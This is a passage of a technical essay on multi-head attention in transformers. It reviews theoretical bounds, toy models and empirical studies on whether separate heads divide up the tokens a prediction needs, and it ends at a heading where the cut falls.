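The number of heads grows this slowly because of a result Spencer proved in 1971. Chan and Jedwab (2016) explain in *Constructions and nonexistence results for suitable sets of permutations* that one half of it rests on a theorem by Erdős and Szekeres. By that theorem, any list of *m*² + 1 different numbers contains *m* + 1 that, read in order, steadily rise or steadily fall. With three heads and 17 candidates, numbered in head 1's order, head 2 must rank some five of them in the same order as head 1 or in reverse, since 17 is 4² + 1. Head 3 must do the same for some three of those five, since 5 is 2² + 1. All the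 heads then rank these three tokens in one order or its reverse. The middle token therefore never comes first, so no head reads it when all three appear, a problem that can't arise with pairs because they have no middle token.

With a fourth head, the same argument requires 257 candidates, and with a fifth, 65,537. Each added head roughly squares this number, so the required number of heads grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Spencer also proved that this growth rate is achievable. For any fixed number *k* of needed tokens, *Separation dimension of sparse graphs* (2014) gives his upper bound as *k*2<sup>*k*</sup> log log *n*, where *n* is the number of candidates.

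More needed tokens are much more expensive than a larger vocabulary. With 12 candidates, four heads can read any three, but a formula that Dushnik proved in 1950 gives eleven heads for any seven. Chan and Jedwab also present a lower bound for large vocabularies, due to Colbourn, which amounts to

$$H \ge \left\lfloor \frac{(k+1)^2}{4} \right\rfloor$$

for *H* heads and *k* needed tokens. This gives at least 9 heads for five tokens, 30 for ten and 36 for eleven. A layer of 32 heads with fixed orders therefore can't guarantee that it will read any eleven needed tokens, whatever the orders are. A guarantee is a demanding standard, however. If 32 heads had random orders, all of them active on the needed tokens, they would read all of a given five about 99.6 per cent of the time.

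All of these results concern coverage, and avoiding duplication is much harder. When seven heads read three tokens, at least four heads must read a token that another head already reads. With as many heads as needed tokens, full coverage and no duplication are the same thing. For three or more heads, the results in Chan and Jedwab imply that fixed orders can achieve this for every possible set only if candidates outnumber heads by at most one, though this limit doesn't apply to two heads. So the toy model's combination of perfect coverage and perfect exclusivity doesn't scale with fixed orders, while coverage alone scales easily.

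Heads can get around this limit in real text because language rarely makes every combination of tokens equally likely to matter. If a prediction needs one name, one number and one verb, three heads that each rank a different one of those classes first will always read different tokens, however many names, numbers and verbs the text contains. The heads then divide the tokens as a by-product of specialising by function. This fails when the needed tokens belong to the same class, as two names do.

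A real head can also avoid the mathematical limits, which apply only while its ranking of tokens stays the same, because that ranking can change with the destination and with what earlier layers wrote. For example, a head could rank numbers first when the destination is "sum" and names first when it is "and". This makes division easier for a real model but harder for researchers to find. Two heads might have opposite rankings for one query and identical rankings for another, so looking for reversed orders in the QK matrices alone could miss the division.

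### Small models whose heads do not divide the tokens

Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, studied another one-layer, attention-only model and got nearly the opposite result. Their model reads a shuffled string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign. It must output 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, then an end-of-sequence marker. The 2s are noise. The researchers mostly used models with 16 heads of dimension 2, and asked whether each head solves the whole task or only part of it.

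The output of a head of dimension 2 is a point on a plane. For each head, Zsámboki and colleagues looked for the straight line that best separated the strings with more 1s from the rest. The line was over 98 per cent accurate for about half of the heads, so each of those heads alone contained nearly all the information the model needed. Accuracy was close to chance for about 40 per cent of the heads and in between for a few. Two heads together were rarely much more accurate than the better one alone. The researchers describe the heads as a "pseudo-ensemble", a group in which each member computes its own answer to the same problem.

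The successful heads gave roughly equal weight to each 0 and each 1, and less than a tenth as much to each 2. In this kind of model, the ratio between a head's weights on two tokens is the same for every input, so the heads didn't divide the 0s and 1s on particular strings either. The heads covered both kinds of needed token but duplicated each other's reading many times over.

Zsámboki and colleagues point out that the heads could in principle divide the tokens, with one counting the 0s, another counting the 1s, and the output layer comparing the counts. But a head's weights sum to one, so a head that reads only 0s outputs the average of their values, which is the same for ten 0s as for a hundred. To count them, it would also have to put some weight on a fixed token, such as the start marker, so that the share going to the 0s could grow with their number. One of the failed heads gave each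 0 about 4,900 times the weight of each 1, and its accuracy was 51 per cent. A head that reads both kinds of token can compare them without a fixed token, because its average moves toward whichever kind is more common.

The two toy models probably came out differently because their tasks use the tokens differently. In the pair puzzle, the model has to identify two particular tokens, and a head that puts all its weight on one of them gives a clear signal. The counting task only requires comparing two quantities, which a single weighted average can do. That one head is enough for counting can't be the whole explanation, because one head of dimension 4 is also enough for the pair puzzle. If this explanation is right, whether heads divide the tokens may depend on what the model has to do with them as well as how many it needs.

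The heads in the counting model did work together, but on the format of the output rather than on reading the string. The model needed nearly all 16 heads to give good answers. When Zsámboki and colleagues tested each head with the others disabled, 15 of the 16 heads did no better than chance, because they were strongly biased toward one of the two answers. The researchers traced these biases to the need to output the end marker after the answer. Training heads together didn't make them better counters. In very small models with an embedding of two coordinates, 1.7 per cent of heads trained alone became perfect counters, compared with 0.2 per cent of heads trained in groups of 64.

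A two-head model trained on a language-like task also seems not to have developed reversed orders. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model with a head dimension of 4. Its training sentences mention two names and repeat one, and the model has to produce the other. Averaged over many prompts, both heads attended to the names, and most to the correct one.

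However, averages like these can hide differences between heads. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that second-layer heads in a small transformer had the same attention patterns on average but could have quite different ones on a given sequence. The heads' effects on performance also did not simply add up, which is preliminary evidence that suggests the heads depended on one another. The two heads in the name model could likewise have read different names on individual prompts without changing their average patterns.

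## Is more than one head needed to read several tokens?

In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, the model's two heads read different signal tokens. The main objection in the discussion under it was that one head could have solved the puzzle by reading both. The commenter was evidently Lawrence Chan, because they refer to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* as their own work.

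### One head that reads both tokens

In Chan's construction, a single head attends equally to every signal token and ignores the noise. Each signal token then adds points to the four answers whose pair contains it, 2 for a mixed pair and 3 for the double:

| Token read | 1-1 | 1-2 | 1-3 | 1-4 | 2-2 | 2-3 | 2-4 | 3-3 | 3-4 | 4-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
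| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

When the context contains a 3 and a 4, the answer for 3-4 gets 4 points, 3-3 and 4-4 get 3 each, and no other answer gets more than 2. When it contains two 3s, 3-3 gets 6 points and the next-highest answers get 4. The head's weights sum to one, so it outputs the average of the two rows, which halves these totals but keeps their order. Training can make the model more confident by scaling up the whole table.

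Each row is the only one with points for its own double, so no row is a combination of the other three. An OV circuit needs at least four dimensions to write four independent rows, which matches the minimum Greenspan and Wynroe reported for one head.

The puzzle can be solved with fewer than four dimensions, although this table needs all four. Suppose a head of dimension 2 copies the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 as arrows of equal length in a plane, at angles of 0, 10, 40 and 60 degrees. The average of two arrows points halfway between them, so the ten pairs give ten different directions. If each answer scores higher the closer the average is to that answer's direction, the correct answer always scores highest. But some directions are only 5 degrees apart, so its lead is small. For a lead of 1, the head would need table entries of about 300, while Chan's table needs entries of at most 6. A narrow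 head can therefore keep several tokens distinct, but only with large weights and high precision.

Even this fails at dimension 1, because the head can only write multiples of one pattern. Unless something else adds to the scores, the only answers that can come first are the one with the pattern's highest entry, when the multiple is positive, and the one with its lowest, when the multiple is negative.

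### The exchange about it

Chan suggested that opposite orders let the heads' errors cancel, assuming that the two trained heads were splitting the one-head solution between them. As evidence of this split, Chan noted that their tables seemed to add up to something like the table above.

They do, but the elimination described earlier also predicts this. When a head reads a 3, it raises the answer for 3-4 only if it ranks 3 above 4, and exactly one of the two heads does. Both heads raise the answer for 3-3. In the idealised model, the two tables add up to 1 for every mixed pair and 2 for every double. With those totals, 3-3, 3-4 and 4-4 would tie if each head split its attention equally between a 3 and a 4. The model gets the right answer only because each head reads a different token, so its heads are not simply carrying out two halves of Chan's solution.

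The author who replied had already found the one-head solution on paper before training anything. In defence of the toy model, the author pointed out that two heads of dimension 1 also solve the puzzle, although they can't use the simple table, and that wider heads still tend towards reversed orders. The first result suggests that one narrow head may not be enough. Need can't explain the second, because one wider head would be enough.

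### How many tokens can one head select?

In the toy puzzle, the head always looks for the same four tokens. In a language model, the needed tokens depend on the destination, so the query has to specify them. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies this with a task called sparse averaging. Each of *N* positions holds a data vector and a list of *q* positions, and the model must output the average of the data vectors at the listed positions.

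They proved that one head can do this to any chosen accuracy if its dimension is at least of the order of *d′* + *q* log *N*, where *d′* is the length of a data vector. The proof allows an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) to prepare the inputs and assumes enough bits of precision. Conversely, for large *q* and *N* of at least 2*q* + 1, a one-layer, one-head model can't get within 1/(2*q*) of the right average if

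$$m\,p \le c\,q$$

where *m* is the head dimension, *p* is the number of bits per number and *c* is a constant. The list can encode *q* independent yes-or-no choices, but it affects the result only through the query, which has room for *mp* bits. So a head needs more dimensions or more precision to select more tokens, although the theorem doesn't say how many tokens a head of dimension 128 can manage.

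Often the model needs the separate items, not just their average. One head can keep them separate if it copies each into its own directions. In another construction by Sanford and colleagues, every position puts its number in one of 2*K* + 1 coordinates, in rotation. A head that averages over the *K* neighbours on each side then outputs a complete list of their numbers. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, extend this to a head wide enough to keep the entire input while attending equally to all of it. They call this impractical because the head dimension has to grow with the length of the text. But a head of dimension 128 could keep four tokens separate by giving each 32 dimensions.

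### What an average loses

If a head attends equally to both nouns in "the dog bit the man", its output would be the same for "the man bit the dog". Adding a position vector to each word doesn't help, because in both sentences the total contains "dog", "man", second position and fifth position, and nothing shows which word goes with which position. The head could preserve the difference by giving the two positions unequal weights, or an earlier layer could write "dog as subject" in a separate direction. Two heads could also preserve it by reading one noun each and writing in different directions.

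Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, describe a related puzzle by Tesfaye and colleagues. The model receives two items, then a 1 or a 2, then a fixed final token, where it must output the first or second item as instructed. With a linear readout, one head can't solve this however wide it is, but two heads of small constant dimension can. One head fails because the final token's query is always the same, so the instruction can't redirect it. This limit no longer applies if the model answers at the position of the 1 or 2, where the query can depend on the instruction. In a deeper model, an earlier layer could carry the instruction to the final position.

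*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) establishes exactly which yes-or-no functions one head can compute when the inputs are 0s and 1s. The model has one attention layer, no MLP and a linear readout at a fixed final token, with no limit on head dimension. One head can compute a function if and only if the inputs can be given fixed weights, positive or negative, so that their weighted sum passes a threshold exactly when the answer is yes. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

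Functions of this kind include whether at least three of five bits are 1, but not whether exactly one of two bits is 1 (XOR). Hsu and Xu explain that the head's outputs for 00 and 11 are the ends of a line segment, and its outputs for 01 and 10 lie on that segment. No threshold can put both ends on one side and the points between them on the other.

Two heads solve XOR easily. One attends much more strongly to 1s than to 0s, so it reads a 1 if either bit is 1. The other does the reverse, so it reads a 1 only if both bits are 1. Subtracting the second result from the first gives XOR. When the bits differ, the heads read different bits, as in the toy model with reversed preference orders and a vocabulary of two.

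However, a task can require many heads without requiring them to divide the tokens. The parity of *n* bits is whether an odd number of them are 1. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that computing it takes exactly *n* heads in a model like the one above, even with unlimited dimension and precision. Each head's contribution is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of terms that depend on at most one bit each. When *k* such fractions are put over a common denominator, each term in the numerator is a product of *k* factors, so it depends on at most *k* bits. With *k* + 1 bits, each term therefore does not depend on at least one bit, and flipping that bit reverses the parity but leaves the term unchanged. The numerator then has the same total over the odd inputs as over the even ones, so *k* heads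 cannot compute the parity of *k* + 1 bits.

In the matching construction, every head reads all the bit positions in the same way. The heads differ in how they split their attention weight between the 1s and everything else, and in what they write, but no head specializes in particular bits.

These limits also depend on the linear readout. Hsu and Xu allowed a polynomial of degree *D* after the attention layer and found that *H* heads can compute the parity of *n* bits exactly when *D* × *H* is at least *n*, so one head is enough for XOR if the readout can square and multiply. Since a language model normally has an MLP after each attention layer, it may need fewer heads than it would with a linear readout.

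### The smallest and largest numbers in a list

Another result by Hsu and Xu is closer to the toy model. The input is a list of *n* whole numbers from 1 to *M*, and linear readouts must be able to recover both the smallest and the largest. Two heads of dimension about 8 ln *M* can do this, one favouring small numbers and the other large ones. The heads again rank the numbers in opposite orders, so if the list contains just two different numbers, one head reads the smaller and the other reads the larger.

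A single head has only one set of scores for both jobs. By the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, which also limited fixed orders earlier, about √*M* of the numbers have scores that only rise or only fall as the numbers get larger. If they rise, the smallest of these numbers gets relatively little weight, and if they fall, the largest does. To remain recognisable, it needs a value vector that stands out from the others. This leads to the requirement

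$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \ge \min\left\{\left\lfloor 1 + \sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

where *d* is the dimension of the value vectors, *p* is the number of binary places in their entries and *ℓ* is their maximum length.

As *M* and *n* grow, one head needs exponentially more resources than two. But the bound is weak for a vocabulary the size of a language model's. With 100,000 possible tokens and a long list, the right-hand side is 317. A head of dimension 128 satisfies the bound if the bracket on the left is 3, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single ordinary head.

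### Matching pairs and triples

Sanford and colleagues also studied when attention can find matching tokens. In pair matching, each position holds a number, and the model must report whether adding another number in the text gives a multiple of *M*. One head of dimension 3 can do this, with MLPs before and after it. It represents numbers as angles on a circle, so that the attention score is highest when two numbers match. When none match, a blank token receives the attention, much like an attention sink.

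Triple matching asks whether two other numbers complete the sum. A single layer of *H* heads fails at this if

$$m\,p\,H \le \frac{c\,N}{\log\log N}$$

for sufficiently large *N* and *M* of at least *N* + 1, even with arbitrary MLPs before and after. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) gives a similar result for *M* = 2*N* − 2, where no one-layer transformer succeeds if its size grows more slowly than every power of *N*. The difficulty is that an attention score compares the destination with one source at a time. Dividing the source tokens among the heads wouldn't solve this, because the model has to compare the sources with each other.

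A second layer can help when the text has more structure. If the two other numbers are always adjacent, two layers with one head each are enough, because the first layer can add up neighbours and the second can match pairs. Sanford and colleagues suspect that language rarely requires pure triple matching. A subject, verb and object usually stand close together, and a model could combine two of them before adding the third. Their theorems don't test this conjecture, but if it is right, it weakens the case for several heads reading all the needed tokens at once.

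### Many narrow heads or a few wide ones?

The task that Yu and colleagues analysed gives the clearest reason to have a head for each needed token. The model must carry out *D* different searches over a sequence of *T* items, such as finding the maximum and the minimum, and combine the results. In a one-layer model, *D* heads of dimension 2 are enough. With only *s* heads, where *s* is less than *D*, reaching an error of *ε* takes a number of parameters that grows at least as fast as 1/*ε*<sup>*k*</sup>, where

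$$k = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(n+1)s + 1} - 1$$

and *n* here is the head dimension. The proof assumes bounded weights, no layer normalisation, and searches that each have a different best match.

The theorem's limit depends heavily on head dimension. For four searches over 1,024 items, three heads of dimension 2 give *k* = 24, which is infeasible in practice. Three heads of dimension 128 give a negative *k*, so the theorem imposes no limit.

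Yu and colleagues also trained one-layer models to add up four different maxima. The error grew with sequence length when the model had fewer than four heads, and fell to about one in a million when it had four. The pattern was similar when they held the total width roughly constant. In a text retrieval task, accuracy stopped depending on length at about 12 heads, but each added head also made the model 32 coordinates wider, so the number of heads may not be the cause.

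If each head carries out one search, the division is exhaustive but not always exclusive, because the same item can win two searches.

For other tasks, splitting the width among more heads hurts performance. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) considers a model that must output whichever of several points is nearest to a given point. One head with the full *d* dimensions of the input can do this almost perfectly. If each head has only *r* dimensions, the number of heads needed for a relative error of *ε* grows roughly like (*d*/*r*)<sup>1/*ε*</sup>, even with only two candidate points. Each narrow head compares only projections of the points, and adding up many of these partial comparisons approximates a full comparison poorly. This result applies to a single layer and random points on a sphere, and a second layer makes the task easier when there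 are few candidates.

Many heads can also help when there is only one token to read. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, fixed the total key dimension of a layer and asked how many relations between tokens the layer could store. When the embeddings have fewer dimensions than there are items, the relations interfere. Spreading them over many small heads reduces the interference, even if each query has only one correct target. The advantage persisted in a full transformer block trained with embeddings from GPT-2. The large number of heads in real models is therefore not evidence that the models need to read many tokens at once.

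Capacity arguments thus show that dividing tokens among heads is one of several solutions a model's weights could implement. It is most useful when heads are narrow or when tokens must stay distinct. These arguments don't show which solution training will produce.

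## Does language require many tokens to be read at once?

The conjecture assumes that predictions often need several tokens at the same destination and in the same layer. Most of the relevant measurements are of how far back a model has to read. They are weak evidence of how many tokens it needs, and even weaker evidence of how many it must read at once.

### Distance, number and simultaneity

After "The keys that Tom lost at the beach were finally", a likely next word is "found". The destination is "finally". Swapping "lost" for "broke" would make "repaired" more likely. Swapping "keys" for "games" would make "found" unlikely, and swapping "were" for "had" would make "been" or "turned" more likely. The prediction therefore depends on at least three source tokens, and the furthest of them, "keys", is eight tokens back if each word is one token.

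The model still doesn't have to read all three at once. In an early layer, one head at the position of "lost" can read "keys" while another at "finally" reads "were". The vector at "lost" then represents something like "lost keys", so "finally" only has to read "lost" in a later layer. No destination reads more than one other token in any layer, even though the distance is eight and the number of tokens to read is three.

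The number of tokens that must be read can also be independent of how far away they are. The next word of a long report may depend on a single name 6,000 tokens earlier, while in "seven five sum" both needed numbers are within two places of the destination.

Some information doesn't come from any particular token. For example, a model can tell that a text is in Spanish from almost any handful of its last fifty words. A single head that averages over all fifty would be enough for this, so a prediction can draw on many tokens without the heads having to divide them among themselves.

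### How much recent context is enough?

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) made an early estimate of how far back LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, use context. They cut off the older context and measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among. On average, about 200 tokens were enough to bring perplexity within 1 per cent or so of its value with unlimited context.

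Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured distance separately for each prediction. Let *p<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*w*) be the probability a model gives to token *w* when it sees only the last *ℓ* tokens, and let *t* be the token that actually comes next. The minimal context length is the smallest *ℓ* at which *t* leads every other token by at least 0.2:

$$\text{MCL} = \min\left\{\ell : p_\ell(t) - \max_{w \neq t} p_\ell(w) \ge 0.2\right\}$$

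They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2) and six collections of text. Three contained stories, news and Wikipedia articles, cut to 1,000 tokens. The others contained government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. For each sampled prediction, they hid everything except the last 32 tokens and then revealed more, 16 or 64 at a time, until the model met the condition. Between 75 and 80 per cent of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The same pattern appeared in seven other languages and in code, mathematics and medical text.

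This is weaker evidence against the premise than it seems. Vakilian and colleagues kept only predictions that the model made correctly and confidently with the full context, so that the models' own failures wouldn't distort the result. But this also removed the harder predictions, which are the most likely to depend on many tokens. In addition, a prediction that needs only a short context may still need many of the tokens in it. A 96-token window has room for dozens, and since the smallest window was 32 tokens, the results don't distinguish a prediction that needs the last three tokens from one that needs the last thirty.

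The condition is also lenient, because it depends only on the top prediction. In one of Vakilian and colleagues' examples, the model predicts "friend" from a medium-length context and predicts "neighbour", the word in the text, only from a longer one. They therefore tried a second measure, the context length at which the whole probability distribution comes close to the one the model produces with the full context. With a loose threshold, short contexts were still usually enough, though less often than under the first measure. With a strict threshold, the required lengths were much more evenly spread, and many predictions in the shorter texts needed nearly the full context.

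The stricter measure is more relevant here, because a token can be needed even if removing it doesn't change the model's top prediction. Training also rewards any increase in the probability of the correct token, so heads can learn to read tokens that raise that probability without changing the top prediction.

### Where the attention of one model goes

A model's attention gives another view of how it uses context. Oskin's survey of Mistral-7B covered 102,400 destinations in passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. It set sinks aside before calculating any shares. The definition of a sink was broad: the marker at the start of the text, the first 64 positions of each passage, every line break, and any other token that took more than 5 per cent of a passage's attention. The remaining 40 per cent of attention went to these places:

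| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention |
| --- | --- |
| The destination token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Earlier matches for the current token, and their neighbours | 5.9% |
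| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and brackets | 5.8% |

Distant content words therefore get about 7 per cent of all attention when sinks are included in the total. Distant function words get nearly as much, but Oskin argues that they act like sinks, because copying from the places where heads attend to them barely helped to predict the model's output. The table may leave out some real reading, since a character's name near the start of a passage would count as a sink, as would a word that heads often attended to from all over the passage.

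The shares could be the same whether a single prediction requires many tokens or few. Distant content words would get the same 18 per cent if every destination depended a little on many of them or if a few destinations depended heavily on one. The totals for individual heads are ambiguous in the same way. The median head gave only 23 per cent of its non-sink attention to its top target in a slightly finer version of this list, and Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse. But a head that reads exactly one token every time would also look diffuse in these totals if the kind of token differed in each context.

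Oskin also tested which heads' attention could be used to forecast the model's next token directly. For each kind of target, the test took the 16 heads that attended to it most and applied simple rules for copying from the places they attended to. These rules added about 1.6 percentage points to the accuracy of a forecast made without attention when the targets were distant content words, but at most 0.08 points when the target was the destination itself, the previous token or the tokens 9 to 16 back. Much of the local attention therefore seems to prepare information for later use instead of supplying the next token directly. Oskin did not disable any heads, though, so this is an inference from where they attend.

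### Gathering information in advance

The final position has less to read if earlier positions have already combined related information. Oskin found signs of this by placing a seven-digit code in a long document and then changing the positions that Mistral-7B assigned to distant tokens. The model still returned the code correctly when every distant token, including all seven digits, had the same position. Attention could no longer use position to tell the digits apart, so their keys and values must already have contained information about their order.

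This information probably comes from a set of heads in the first two layers. Oskin traced the inputs of 248 heads whose keys depend on it. For 167 of them, the strongest input came from heads in those two layers. These early heads put 49 per cent of their attention on the previous token, compared with about 2 per cent for heads in general.

The model may select a fact before the final position. In another experiment, the document contained four codes under different names, and the question asked for one of them by name. Oskin hid the right code from all positions before a chosen point. When the code was visible from the name in the question onwards, the model always found it. When it became visible only after the name, one to four tokens before the answer, the model found it about half the time. When it was visible only from the position that predicts the answer, the model found it about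 a quarter of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The model apparently has to look up the code while processing the name.

Gathering in advance has a limit, because an earlier position has no access to later tokens. In "seven five sum", the position of "five" can read "seven", so "sum" needs to read only the position of "five". But at "five", the next word could still be "sum", "product" or something that makes one of the numbers irrelevant, so that position has to store both numbers in case they are needed. A vector of fixed width can't do this for every combination of facts in a long document. Gathering in advance should therefore work best for words that usually belong together, such as a verb and its object, and worst for scattered facts that only a later question connects.

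### Later layers

If no head reads a needed token in one layer, a head in the next layer still can. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so it could read five needed tokens one per layer and have most of its layers left, provided it doesn't need to combine them early. The opportunities to read such tokens do seem to be spread across layers. Oskin found that 490 heads attended most to distant content words, and that every layer had some of these heads. Of the 40 heads whose targets best predicted the next token, 37 were spread over two ranges that together make up 15 of the 32 layers.

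A needed token left unread in one layer therefore need not cause an error, so there is less pressure on heads in the same layer to read every needed token between them. This doesn't show that the model spreads its reading over several layers on any particular prediction. A later section discusses how a single representation can be spread over several layers.

### Listing facts and comparing them

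Generating text gives a model a third way to spread out its reading. If a user asks for five facts from a document, the model can retrieve the first, write it down, and then retrieve the second. Each answer becomes part of the context, so the model can use it to tell which facts remain. Many long-context tests with several planted facts therefore don't measure whether a model can read several facts at once.

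*Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) gave 17 models long lists of random keys and values and asked for the values of up to 25 keys. For the stronger models, the number of values requested had very little effect on accuracy, and the length of the list mattered much more. But each value was a string of 32 random characters, which took a couple of dozen tokens to write. A model that answered for all 25 keys therefore wrote hundreds of tokens, and to write each one it needed only the current value and its place in the list.

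In another of their tasks, each value was the key to another pair, and the model had to follow this chain and give only the last value. Accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. The model can't read a chain all at once either, because it must find each pair to know which one to look for next. Without written intermediate steps, the lookups have to happen in successive layers or positions. The task is hard because of the number of steps, and adding heads to the same layer would not reduce it.

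A task that requires comparing facts before answering is closer to the situation the conjecture describes. In *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning*, Agrawal, Dang and colleagues (2024) hid sentences such as "The special magic Paris number is: 2243738" in news articles. They asked models for the number when there was one such sentence, and for the largest number when there were two or three. They told the models to answer briefly and limited them to 50 tokens, so the models typically gave the number immediately, and its first digit already depended on all the candidates. In English, the best models' accuracy fell from about 96 per cent with one number to 40 per cent with three.

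A model that found all three numbers and picked one at random would score 33 per cent, as would a model that found only one of them. The result therefore can't show whether the models failed to read the numbers or failed to compare them. Having the same models list all three numbers without comparing them would help tell these apart. The models were also from 2024, and a model that writes out its reasoning first can list the numbers before comparing them.

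Even this task doesn't force the model to read three numbers at one position in one layer. The question came after the articles, so the model could look up numbers at several positions within the question before it had to answer. A strict test would need a single-token question followed immediately by a single-token answer, with the facts arranged so that earlier positions couldn't usefully combine them.

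### A language model with one head

Another approach is to remove heads and measure how much worse the model becomes. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) did this for reasons related to human reading. According to cue-based retrieval theory in psychology, people keep only one to three items in focus at a time and retrieve perhaps one or two earlier items from memory at each word. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 heads, which on this view would mean 144 retrievals per word. If the theory is right, people understand language without reading many earlier words at once, although they also carry forward a running interpretation of the sentence.

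Timkey and Linzen trained a simple recurrent network with a single attention head on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The head could read from every earlier position. In versions that also learned to label the grammatical role of each word, the network reached a perplexity of 63.3, compared with 76.2 for the same network without attention and about 65 to 68 for LSTMs of similar size. The single head clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show what a second head would have added, and the recurrent part of the network could also carry information forward.

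The attention head in Timkey and Linzen's study learned to find a verb's subject far more often than chance, but it rarely concentrated on that one word. It often attended broadly to many earlier positions, and Timkey and Linzen suggested that this may be the best strategy for predicting the next word. In test sentences such as "The drawer with the handle really open", the subject got only 53 to 56 per cent of the attention that went to the two nouns, even when the other noun didn't match the verb in number. The subject's share fell further when the other noun did match, as "handles" does. A single head can take in several tokens by averaging them, but the average then includes the wrong ones too.

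More heads can reduce this problem without dividing the tokens among themselves. Timkey and Linzen studied heads in GPT-2 that link verbs to their subjects. One head was distracted by nouns that matched the verb in number but not by nouns that fit its meaning, and another showed the opposite pattern. Two such heads would normally read the same subject, and a later layer could combine their outputs to reduce the effect of either's mistakes.

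### Changing the number of heads in a transformer

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SAS*, trained transformers of about 125 million parameters on scientific papers, with 1 to 96 heads per layer and a fixed total width of 768. Perplexity was 6.08 with one head per layer, fell to 5.82 with 12, and rose again as the heads became very narrow. The model with one head per layer couldn't divide tokens among heads in the same layer, yet it was only about 4 per cent worse than the model with 12. But each of its heads was wide enough to copy several tokens into separate directions, the model had other layers to work with, and the texts were only 512 tokens long.

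Adding heads to a model without narrowing them also adds parameters, so some improvement is expected. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) reports that when heads are added this way, the loss falls along a power law towards a constant at every model size and context length tested, so each additional head helps less than the one before. This would make sense if most predictions needed only a few heads reading separately, but it is weak evidence because almost any added resource gives diminishing returns.

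The most informative comparison is the most recent. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, kept the total width fixed and varied only how they split it. They changed every fourth layer, the only ones that could see the whole context. The other layers saw just the last 512 tokens and kept the same few heads throughout. The benchmark scores are averages over 13 tasks, most of them retrieval tasks, at lengths from about 4,000 to 262,000 tokens:

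| Model size | Heads × head dimension | Loss after pretraining | Long-context score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 16 × 128 | 1.908 | 31.3 |
| 0.6 billion | 8 × 256 | 1.908 | 35.5 |
| 0.6 billion | 4 × 512 | 1.913 | 41.2 |
| 3 billion | 32 × 128 | 1.705 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 16 × 256 | 1.704 | 36.7 |
| 3 billion | 8 × 512 | 1.700 | 50.9 |

On ordinary text, four heads were almost as good as sixteen, and eight were slightly better than thirty-two. If predictions often required more than four heads to read different tokens in the same layer, the four-head model should have had a clearly higher loss. This is the best evidence here against a strong version of the premise, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. Four heads can still divide four tokens among themselves, and a head of dimension 512 can read several by itself. A small number of predictions that require reading many tokens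 at once would also hardly affect the average loss.

The models with fewer heads had higher retrieval scores at both sizes, but the scores varied a lot between training runs of the smaller models, and Tokui and colleagues trained each of the larger ones only once. The number of heads that fetch planted facts stayed about the same, at six to eight in the smaller models, even though the number of heads that could attend to the whole context fell from 96 to 24.

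Tokui and colleagues also trained smaller models with eight heads in which queries and keys had a different dimension from values. Models with wide queries and keys and narrow values scored 37.8, while those with narrow queries and keys and wide values scored 31.3, no better than the model with sixteen narrow heads. For finding facts in a long text, how precisely a head can select the right token seems to matter more than how much it can copy or how many heads the model has.

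## When an answer needs two parts of the prompt, do different heads fetch them?

Researchers can't tell how a model uses its heads from how few it could work with, so they trace circuits, the sets of components that produce one behaviour. They do this with prompts where they already know which tokens the model needs.

Early evidence came from translation models. In 2019, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* identified heads that read adjacent tokens, followed grammatical relations or read rare words, and several heads followed the same grammatical relation. After further training, an English–Russian model could lose 38 of its 48 encoder heads, which read the original sentence, with a drop of only 0.15 in BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. But sorting heads by what they usually read doesn't show whether they divided up the words that a particular prediction depended on.

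### A subject and a relation

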